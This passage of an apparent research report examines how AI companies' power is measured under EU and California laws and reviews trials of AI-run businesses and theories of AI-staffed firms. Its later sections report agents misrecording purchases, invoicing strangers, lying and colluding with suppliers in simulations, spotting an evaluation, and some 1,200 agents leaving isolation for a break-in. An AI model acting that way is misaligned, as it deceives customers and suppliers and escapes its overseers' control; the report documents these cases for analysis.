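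- **Size:** turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
- **End users:** at least 45 million a month in the EU.
- **Business users:** at least 10,000 a year in the EU.
- **Duration:** enough users of both kinds in each of the last three financial years.

Alphabet is a gatekeeper, unlike the two AI developers. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed seven gatekeepers in April, with 23 services between them. Eight of the services belong to Alphabet, including Google Search, Android, Chrome and YouTube.

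OpenAI already meets some of the conditions. Its $852 billion valuation is nearly ten times the minimum, so it meets the size condition regardless of its European turnover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the number required.

The duration requirement is a bigger obstacle. Vermeulen and Lemoine recall that ChatGPT was only about to gain web access in 2023, so its search function is very unlikely to have had 45 million European users throughout that year. In an index, OpenAI's high valuation could offset its short history, but the DMA's numerical test does not allow this. The Commission can still designate a company if it is foreseeable that its position will become entrenched, though fewer duties then apply.

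It is also unclear which of the DMA's service categories ChatGPT belongs to. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that AI services outside these categories are not covered. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* discusses the most likely category, virtual assistants. The DMA defines these as software that responds to requests and, in doing so, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". A chatbot that only answers questions may not qualify, but an agent that books a hotel probably would.

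The category also determines who counts as a business user. A search engine's business users are the businesses whose websites it indexes, so ChatGPT would easily have 10,000. A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offer applications through it, and there may be far fewer.

Anthropic easily meets the market value threshold, but there is no public evidence that 45 million people in the EU use Claude each month. The Commission has said it will assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. In June, Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that large technology companies were giving EU officials user numbers for their assistants.

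### Gatekeepers that don't meet the numbers

On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud services subject to the DMA. Both companies were already gatekeepers for other services, but neither cloud service met the numerical test. Cloud companies sell mostly to businesses, which makes end users hard to count. A bank that runs its app on AWS is one customer, but two million people may depend on AWS every day through that app.

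The Commission therefore used another route, which lets it designate a service after a market investigation. It considers size, market position, barriers to switching and how many related services the company owns. According to Kirkwood, the Commission found that AWS and Azure had held strong positions for nearly two decades and that proprietary technology made it hard for customers to leave. AWS has about 28% of the world market, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%.

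AI was part of the European Commission's case against Amazon and Microsoft. In June, its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described their AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Amazon sells Claude, and Microsoft sells both Claude and OpenAI's models. The AI developers' success has therefore probably strengthened the suppliers they depend on.

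The designation could in turn help the developers. One DMA rule bars a gatekeeper from restricting how customers switch between software services they reach through its platform. If the rule covers AI models, Amazon would find it harder to push customers from Claude to its own Nova models. However, Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's rules were written with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well they work there. Google Cloud also sells both Claude and a rival model, but the Commission has not designated it.

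A service can also meet the thresholds without being designated a gatekeeper. Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that Apple Maps and Apple Ads had reached them, but argued against designation. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* reports that the Commission agreed in February 2026, noting that relatively few Europeans used Apple Maps and that Apple's advertising business was small. A company that meets the thresholds has to show why it isn't a gatekeeper, but if it falls below them, the Commission has to show why it is.

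AWS and Azure have six months to comply, and a gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Designation is evidence that a company had power over its customers, but these obligations may reduce that power. More designations could follow, since Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* that the EU plans further investigations into AI and cloud computing.

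### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with risks from online content, has a simpler threshold. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The threshold doesn't depend on revenue, market value or business users, and there is no three-year condition.

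ChatGPT crossed that threshold before OpenAI qualified as a gatekeeper. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, children and users' mental health. Google Search has had the same status since 2023.

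The services designated in August included the gaming platform Roblox but not Claude. Anthropic's revenue is many times larger than Roblox's, but designation under the DSA depends on how many people a service reaches, and Roblox reaches more than Claude.

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites". The DMA's definition is very similar, so the decision strengthens the case for treating ChatGPT as a search engine under that law.

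The new duties include independent audits and access to data. Researchers may therefore be able to use information that only OpenAI has had until now to study how ChatGPT influences its users.

### Thresholds based on training compute

The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, use training compute as a sign that a model might be dangerous. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

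California's threshold for a "frontier" model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue condition exempts smaller companies from this requirement, even if their models are just as capable.

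Neither law helps to rank the leading companies, because all of them are so far above the thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, about a fifth of the H100's highest 8-bit speed. The time needed to reach the EU threshold is

10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. Reaching California's threshold would take about 29 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each used more than ten times as many chips at the end of 2025, so their leading models have almost certainly passed both. The revenue condition is just as easy for them. At third-quarter rates, Alphabet takes in $500 million in about nine hours, Anthropic in less than three days and OpenAI in less than five.

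| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA gatekeeper | no | no | yes, for eight services |
| DSA very large service | yes, for ChatGPT's search function | no | yes, for Google Search and others |
| AI Act presumption of systemic risk | almost certainly | almost certainly | almost certainly |
| California large frontier developer | almost certainly | almost certainly | almost certainly |

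The number of entries for each company (four for Alphabet, three for OpenAI and two for Anthropic) doesn't measure their relative power, because the laws cover different things. The DMA is about businesses' dependence on a platform, the DSA about public reach, and the other two laws about dangerous models. A company with a highly capable model and no customers could meet the EU's compute threshold. None of the tests covers lobbying or control over chips, and unlike the thresholds for mergers, none depends on a deal taking place.

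### The proposed AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite measure of power in AI. They hope it could influence policy as the Human Development Index did when it drew attention to health and education as well as income. The index treats power as a relationship, so it starts with pairs of actors instead of giving each actor a score.

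For each pair, the researchers would describe A's power over B as a vector, an ordered list of entries:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

The first four entries are Dahl's parts of power, and the costs are those of exerting influence and of complying with it. B's power over A needs a separate vector because it can be very different from A's power over B. The degree of power also has to be estimated separately for each kind of behaviour that A might change.

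Kim and colleagues begin with four groups: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. These form 12 ordered pairs, so at six entries per pair the index would need at least 72 entries. This version couldn't compare OpenAI with Alphabet, because both belong to the technology sector. The researchers recognise that the groups are not uniform and suggest that the final index could divide the sector into individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the six large technology firms alone would form 56 ordered pairs and need 336 entries.

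The researchers recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, which collects expert judgments over several rounds. Participants answer anonymously, so a well-known executive has less influence over the others. In the first round, they would say what the index should capture. In later rounds, they would settle which actors to include, how to measure each entry, where to find the data and what to do when data are missing. After each round, the organisers would summarise the answers and show how much support each idea had, and participants could revise their views. The process would end when the answers stopped changing much.

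Stable answers can still be wrong, and the result depends on who takes part. The researchers would find participants partly through existing contacts, which could produce a group with similar views. They therefore suggest recruiting people from any missing backgrounds, such as small technology companies.

The design follows a handbook on composite indicators from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook has ten steps:

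1. Develop a theory of what the index measures.
2. Select the data.
3. Estimate missing values.
4. Study how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put the indicators on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how much the results depend on these choices.
8. Return to the data to see what drives the scores.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results.

Kim and colleagues complete only the first step and outline how experts could carry out the rest. They publish no scores, and nobody appears to have computed the index since. Their examples, such as technology companies attracting academic researchers with high pay, illustrate what power might include but don't measure it.

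### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Even a simple index of two indicators shows how much depends on scaling and weighting. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $10 billion. At the end of 2025 Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents, against OpenAI's 1.74 million. Dividing each figure by the leader's puts both indicators on a scale from 0 to 1. If w is the weight on compute, a company's score is

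score = (1 − w) × (revenue ÷ 17) + w × (compute ÷ 1.74)

| Company | Revenue, scaled | Compute, scaled | Score with equal weights | Score with two-thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Anthropic leads when the weights are equal, but OpenAI leads when compute has more than about 57% of the weight. Even equal weights assume that $1.7 billion of quarterly revenue gives a company as much power as 174,000 H100-equivalents, and no theory of power supports that ratio or any other.

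The two indicators also have different dates. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, just after the compute estimates, was less than $5 billion, under a third of the figure used here. Both developers have added a great deal of compute since those estimates. The scores therefore combine Anthropic's recent sales with its much smaller computing capacity of nine months earlier, and don't describe either company at any one time.

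Differences in accounting can reverse the ranking too. OpenAI's revenue would be roughly $14 billion if it counted sales through partners as Anthropic does. With equal weights, OpenAI would then lead 0.91 to 0.84.

Adding Alphabet to the comparison also puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, although neither developer's own figures have changed. Alphabet leads on both measures, with $127.6 billion of revenue and about 3.42 million H100-equivalents running. With equal weights and the original revenue figures, OpenAI scores 0.29 and Anthropic 0.24. Dividing by Alphabet's revenue shrinks Anthropic's revenue lead from 0.41 to 0.05, while dividing by Alphabet's compute shrinks OpenAI's compute lead only from 0.32 to 0.16.

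Multiplying the indicators instead of adding them solves this problem. With equal weights, the score is the geometric mean of scaled revenue and scaled compute, or the square root of their product. Anthropic's score is then about 8% higher than OpenAI's whether or not the comparison includes Alphabet. The Human Development Index has used a geometric mean since 2010, partly so that a high score in one area makes up less easily for a low score in another.

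A geometric mean has the drawback that a company with zero on any indicator scores zero overall. If the index used compute owned instead of compute used, OpenAI and Anthropic would both score close to zero. The method still needs weights, and Anthropic would lose its lead if compute had more than about 58% of the weight.

The handbook's seventh step is meant to reveal this kind of instability. An analyst could recalculate the additive index with every possible weight and report how often each company came first. If all weights were equally likely, Anthropic would lead in 57% of cases using the published revenue figures, but in only 36% if OpenAI's revenue were set at $14 billion. Neither result would justify claiming that one developer is more powerful.

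### A profile instead of a single number

Kim and colleagues say that common mistakes include measuring power with a single number and reducing it to resources such as money. They think it is futile to look for one figure that describes a technology company's power over everyone. Their framework allows some adding up, but they warn that its dimensions may not be comparable. They would publish a profile of each actor's power over the others and a written explanation alongside any scores.

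A profile of Amazon and Anthropic might look like this:

| Part of power | Amazon over Anthropic | Anthropic over Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | chips, a cloud marketplace, shares and loans | Claude models that Amazon's customers want |
| Means | delaying chips, raising fees, promoting Nova | releasing new models first on other clouds |
| Scope | where Anthropic runs Claude and how it sells it | marketplace fees and access to new chips |
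| Degree | not measured | not measured |
| Cost of using the power | risk to business worth about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, and to the value of its stake | lost sales, with at least $110 billion still due to Amazon |
| Cost of complying | higher fees, or work to adapt software | lower fees, or fewer chips for other customers |

Amazon has more ways to influence Anthropic than Anthropic has to influence Amazon, and it would probably lose less by using them. The profile also shows what evidence is missing. Nobody outside the companies knows how much more likely Anthropic is to move work to Amazon's chips after Amazon asks, or how often Amazon lowers a fee to keep Claude.

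Researchers could repeat this profile after June 2027, when AWS has to comply with the DMA. If Amazon had stopped favouring Nova in its marketplace by then, the entries for means and scope would change, but an index based on revenue and compute might stay the same.

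## What businesses run by AI agents have achieved so far

AI agents run some vending machines, a shop, a café and a few small internet businesses. Most of the trials with published results have lost money. These businesses are much smaller than Amazon or Anthropic, but they are the best direct evidence of what happens when AI agents make most of the operating decisions.

### Measures of autonomy

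Claims that AI runs a business or platform need checking. Oreskovic (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network where as many as 1.5 million AI agents supposedly talked to one another on their own. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled most of them, or one person for every 88 agents. Some companies have also announced "AI CEOs" that only gave advice. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* reports that the spirits company Dictador appointed a robot as its experimental chief executive, but its human executives still made the major decisions.

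The most direct measure of autonomy is which decisions need a person's approval. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up whose agents run three small businesses, has published its system for deciding which ones do. The software checks each proposed action against the owner's rules, then runs it (with or without notifying the owner), asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let the agents issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

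Counting decisions can make a business look more autonomous than it is. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a month and the owner has to approve ten of them, the agent makes 99% of decisions alone. But if those ten account for 80% of the money spent, the agent controls only 20% of the spending. How often the owner refuses also matters, because an owner who approves every request may not be deciding anything.

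Whoever holds the bank account, the lease and the employment contracts can usually close the business, so an agent may run a shop for months and still need their permission to continue. Independence can also be measured by how long agents work without help. For example, agents that need 15 human interventions in 30 days average two days between interventions. Running time alone is a poor measure because an agent can be idle for much of it.

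Revenue per employee is a common measure of automation, but it depends on which employees are counted. The Logic reports that Skyfall has 25 staff. If its three businesses earned a combined $1 million a year, revenue per employee would be $40,000 counting all of Skyfall's staff, but $1 million counting only the businesses' own staff, if they had just one employee between them. The $40,000 figure probably understates how automated the businesses are, because some of Skyfall's staff are developing software that could later run many other businesses.

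Profit calculations should include the cost of running the models. A café that sells $100 of coffee a day and spends $60 on ingredients has $40 left, but if its agent uses $50 worth of tokens a day, the café loses $10 before it pays rent or wages. The calculations should also include the value of the time people spend supervising the agent, even if nobody charges the café for it.

The table compares the main trials that used real money. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models, ran the shop, the café and the trial of 15 new businesses.

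| Trial | Starting point | Length | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, San Francisco | $100,000 | since April 2026 | signed the lease, employed the staff, reviewed a dismissal | no profit by September |
| Café, Stockholm | a leased café | since spring 2026 | prepared and served the food and drink | no profit by November |
| Skyfall's Steve-001 | three existing businesses | over two months for two, a week for the third | set goals, approved major decisions | revenue mixed, profit not published |
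| Bottleneck Labs | $300 for each of seven agents | 72 hours | stopped two agents | no revenue from customers |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | 77 hours | set the rules but gave no help | all 15 lost money |

### Vending machines

Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". By June 2026 he doubted that people could do much better. But he gave no sales or profit figures, and his company benefits if people believe him, because it has since released Pion, a platform for running businesses this way.

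Journalists have found weaknesses in agents that run businesses. When Andon Labs and Anthropic put a vending machine run by an AI agent in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give products away and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish (Retail Customer Experience, *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco*, 2026). In 2026 about 25 Fortune journalists tried to manipulate a later agent, which had to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference, so the supplies only just arrived in time.

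The later agent was apparently harder to trick, although the two groups of journalists used different tests. Its trouble handling many requests at once matters more for growth, because a larger business receives more simultaneous requests. Petersson acknowledged the problem but still estimated that AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the vending machine network was small enough for staff to check almost every customer conversation. They couldn't read all of the agents' reasoning and messages to one another, so they used other AI agents to look for obvious problems. With thousands of machines, staff couldn't read most customer conversations either, and the business would have to rely much more on automated checks.

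### A shop and a café

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Andon Market and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna also interviewed and hired the staff, though Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

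Soon after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The store missed that forecast. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of tokens. At a loss of $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 would run out in seven or eight months, with about two years of the lease still to run. The monthly loss may be smaller, because some of the first $40,000 presumably paid for fittings and opening stock.

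The shop's first dismissal shows how much Luna still depended on people. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but it lost track of the policy and responded with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

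In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna accepted the title of "de facto CEO" but mentioned a board of advisers at Andon Labs. One of the shop's clerks felt as if he was running the store while "an AI that has a checklist" gave him tasks. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking for it to be removed, but the clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

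Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a more promising start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of more than $4,000 in the first 14 days, or about $290 a day. Its agent, Mona, had hired two baristas and made unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes both payments, they made up nearly a third of it.

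Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and its token costs often equalled or exceeded the day's revenue. At $10 a sale, revenue on those days would be less than $100, about a third of the early average. The café's first two weeks were therefore a poor guide to its later performance.

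Curiosity probably inflated those early sales. Andon Market's own post *On Running a Real Business* says that some people visited because AI ran the shop, and that this wouldn't support it for three years. Mona also made basic buying mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). But a café that buys the right stock can still fail for lack of customers, and human owners often struggle to find them too. Without similar cafés run by people to compare it with, it's hard to know how much of the loss the agent caused.

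### Skyfall's three businesses

Skyfall buys businesses that already have customers, so it doesn't need to find a first one. Its system, Steve-001, is a group of AI agents with different jobs, such as marketing and engineering. The system uses a computer model of each business to predict the effect of an action, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates the model. A human owner chooses the goals and approves the most important decisions.

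Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue rose by 127.7%, while another's was 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it. The third had joined too recently to judge. Skyfall said in July that it wanted to double a business's revenue within six months, and according to the company's own figures, the first business has already done so.

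Skyfall's announcement doesn't give the revenue in dollars, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the first business had started at $5,000 a month and the second at $100,000, their combined revenue would have risen by only 3%. If the starting amounts had been reversed, it would have risen by 121%. The announcement doesn't give profit either, so the growth may have cost more in advertising and tokens than it brought in.

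It is also unclear how much of the growth Steve-001 caused. Skyfall measured growth over a quarter but had been running the business on Steve for only "over two months", so the quarter may include a few weeks when someone else ran it. The second business had been shrinking for five years, so its 3% fall could be a slight improvement. If it had been losing 2% of its revenue a month, one would expect a fall of 4% or 5% after so short a time, which is hardly different from 3%.

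Outsiders will find these results difficult to check because Skyfall planned to publish a dashboard for each business without naming the business. Nobody can compare the dashboards with company accounts or ask customers. Skyfall also selected the businesses, reports the results and wants to sell the technology. It has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups. These would provide a better test if Skyfall published the starting revenue and eventual profit of all five, including any that failed.

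Skyfall reported one failure, in which a marketing agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same task back and forth during a website update, partly because one of them lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Researchers have begun to study coordination problems like this more systematically.

### Businesses started from nothing

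In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the research group Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300, a bank account, an email address and an unlocked Mac mini, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. The agents took 27,053 actions with their tools and sent 2,797 emails, but attracted only 11 genuine visitors to their websites and no paying customers. The only revenue was $5 that one agent, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, had paid itself.

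The agents spent about $360 of their money, but running the models cost around $2,800, bringing the total to about $290 per visitor. Almost every agent was in a sleep mode most of the time, and one stayed in it for more than 40 hours.

Two agents sent invoices to strangers for work nobody had ordered. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had reached the limits of its email accounts, so it switched to a payment service that emails each invoice to the customer. It sent 50 invoices for a total of $12,350, and the Grok agent billed another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. Counting issued invoices as sales would give the trial a total of $12,431, but customers paid nothing.

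In Andon Labs' own trial, Make Me a Million-Bench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that every business had its own bank account, debit card and web hosting, and could create more agents to help. The businesses had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs banned them from sending unsolicited messages.

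Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service. A model that did nothing and kept its $1,000 would have beaten it, so ranking by profit over 77 hours rewards caution more than business skill.

Claude was the only model to make any sales. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude had $698 in revenue and lost an average of $203 per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for each business, which show that Claude's five made 11 sales and lost $1,013 in total. If the losses are spending minus revenue, Claude spent about $156 per sale and took in $63. Half of the total loss came from one business that printed funeral programmes at short notice.

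These are poor results, but few people could start a company and make a profit in three days either. Some of Claude's spending might have paid off later, for example if an advertisement had brought in customers who returned. A trial of several months, with people starting businesses under the same rules, would be much more informative.

### Simulated businesses

Simulations can cover a longer period, and researchers can repeat them. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, restock and handle refunds, and some suppliers cheat or go out of business. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

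The table gives average balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and shows each balance as a share of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. Epoch AI cites that estimate as evidence that even the best models fall far short of skilled people.

| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
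| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Astra multiplied its $500 by 31, but that return is weak evidence of how large an AI-run business could become, because one machine has a limited number of customers. The $63,000 figure is also only an estimate, not the result of people running the same simulation. Still, the simulations suggest that models can keep a simple business going for a year, which the trials with real money were too short to test.

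A stronger model doesn't always score higher. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model recognised the test and recalled from Andon Labs' paper that each product had a set price elasticity and base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A few weeks later the same model was the only one to sell anything in the real-money trial, so its simulated score was a poor guide to how it would compare with other models in a real business.

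Some of the simulated profit came from conduct that could ruin a real company. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries from suppliers. In an earlier contest between three models, the agents agreed on prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Real suppliers could stop delivering or sue, so profit earned this way overstates what an agent could earn from people who remember how it treated them.

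### Automation inside AI developers

At Andon Market, an agent decides what to buy and people stack the shelves. The leading AI developers have automated a different part of the business. AI writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research, but people still choose the strategy, sign the contracts and appoint the managers. For example, people decided on Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments and its share offering.

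The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how far AI runs a developer. If programming were 40% of the company's work and AI did 90% of it, AI would do 36% of the total. Even that figure would not show who decides which models to train and when to release them.

Revenue per employee can also exaggerate automation at these companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which would be $13.6 million per employee if it has 5,000 employees, or $6.8 million if it has 10,000. But Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, and subtracting this cost reduces both figures by nearly 60%. The remaining revenue per employee is still very high, but it also reflects fast-growing demand and work done by suppliers' staff, so it doesn't measure how much of the company's own work AI has taken over.

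In Dahl's example, a president announces policies that the head of sales proposed. A developer's managers might similarly go on signing plans that AI agents had written. Records of how often managers rejected or substantially changed those plans would help show whether people were still directing the company.

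## Why a firm staffed by AI might grow larger than a human one

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms don't keep growing until one employs everyone. Some companies now employ more than a million people, but none has come close to that. If the limits on a firm's size come from the people inside it, an organisation staffed by AI agents could in principle outgrow today's large technology firms.

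Coase compared the cost of buying from another business with the cost of doing the job inside the firm. Buying means finding a supplier, agreeing a price and checking the work. Doing the job inside avoids those costs, but someone has to direct the employees, which gets harder as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside. For example, a chain of shops might pay a delivery company $100,000 a year and spend $10,000 negotiating and supervising the contract. If its own drivers would cost $95,000, it should hire them as long as managing them costs less than $15,000. Managing them might cost much less than that in a small chain, but more in one with a thousand departments.

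AI can change the costs of both contracting and management. If an agent could negotiate and supervise the delivery contract for $1,000, the firm would save money by hiring drivers only if managing them cost less than $6,000. AI could therefore make firms smaller by lowering the cost of contracting, or larger by lowering the cost of management.

### What changes when the staff are AI agents

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the usual obstacles to a firm's growth seem specific to human workers. Their paper surveys open questions and doesn't test this claim, but it helps separate the obstacles AI might remove from those it might not.

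The clearest difference is that a firm staffed by AI can copy its skilled workers. A human firm that wants a second outstanding engineer has to find one and outbid other employers, whereas a second copy of an AI engineer needs only the compute to run it. Compute is scarce too, but a company can use the same chips for engineering one day and sales the next.

Sharing knowledge should also be easier. Experienced employees know much that they can't put into words, and some of what they say gets lost between departments. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can hand over their complete working notes. Hadfield and Koh describe a possible feedback loop in which agents produce data as they work, developers use the data to improve the model, and every copy benefits. The company's costs would then fall as it grew.

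Whether AI staff would have fewer conflicting incentives is harder to judge. Human employees may avoid work or put their careers ahead of the company, and developers can try to train agents that do neither. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that even agents copied from one model may pursue competing goals, so an AI manager would still need to audit its subordinates. Agents have also worked together on something other than their assigned task. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board during a security test, and around 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

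Coase's successors have studied managers' limited attention more than any other obstacle to a firm's growth. A company can run extra copies of an AI manager, but the copies have to keep track of one another's decisions. Even a single agent can lose track of its own decisions, as happened with the attendance policy at Andon Market.

Copying also creates a problem, because identical agents tend to make the same mistakes. Human firms have this problem to a lesser degree. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road that would have saved them time. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. The researchers attribute this to identical models acting on shared information.

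*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar loss when nine agents chose between services that could have completed eight of their requests. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. Agents did markedly worse when all nine received the same number, even though they chose each service about equally often overall. A company can therefore share too much among its agents, although this problem seems easy to fix.

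### How coordination sets the size of a firm

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn Coase's question into a mathematical model. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Koh also co-wrote the survey above, so the two papers are not independent. The model separates competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In the main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

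F ÷ m = L × e^(φm ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here L is competence, φ sets the gain from dividing up the work, and c is the workers' average coordination. The gain from dividing up work rises quickly and then levels off. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives the size at which output per worker is highest:

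φ ÷ (1 + m)² = (1 − c) ÷ (1 + m), so m = φ ÷ (1 − c) − 1

The firm's best size does not depend on how competent its workers are. If every worker became twice as good at the job, the firm would produce twice as much, but its best size would stay the same. Coordination has a very large effect on the best size. The table uses the researchers' value of 1.75 for φ.

| Coordination (c) | Best number of workers |
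|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| above 1 | no limit |

The value of φ is only illustrative, so the sizes don't describe real companies. The important result is that they rise steeply as c approaches 1. When c is above 1, each extra agent adds more to its colleagues' work than it takes away by using their attention, so output per worker keeps rising however large the firm gets.

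Imas and colleagues use the model to describe how firms might shrink before one becomes gigantic and then shrinks again. Firms can shrink at first because AI gets better at its tasks before it gets good at coordinating. In a hypothetical firm, human staff have a coordination of 0.95 and AI agents have 0.75. If half the workers are AI, the average is 0.85 and the best size is about 11. If the agents become so skilled that the firm raises their share to three-quarters, the average falls to 0.80 and the best size to about 8.

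There is some evidence of this first stage. Imas and colleagues cite research that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups of the same age. But agents also count as workers in the model, so a start-up with 15 people and 200 agents might be larger than a rival with 20 people.

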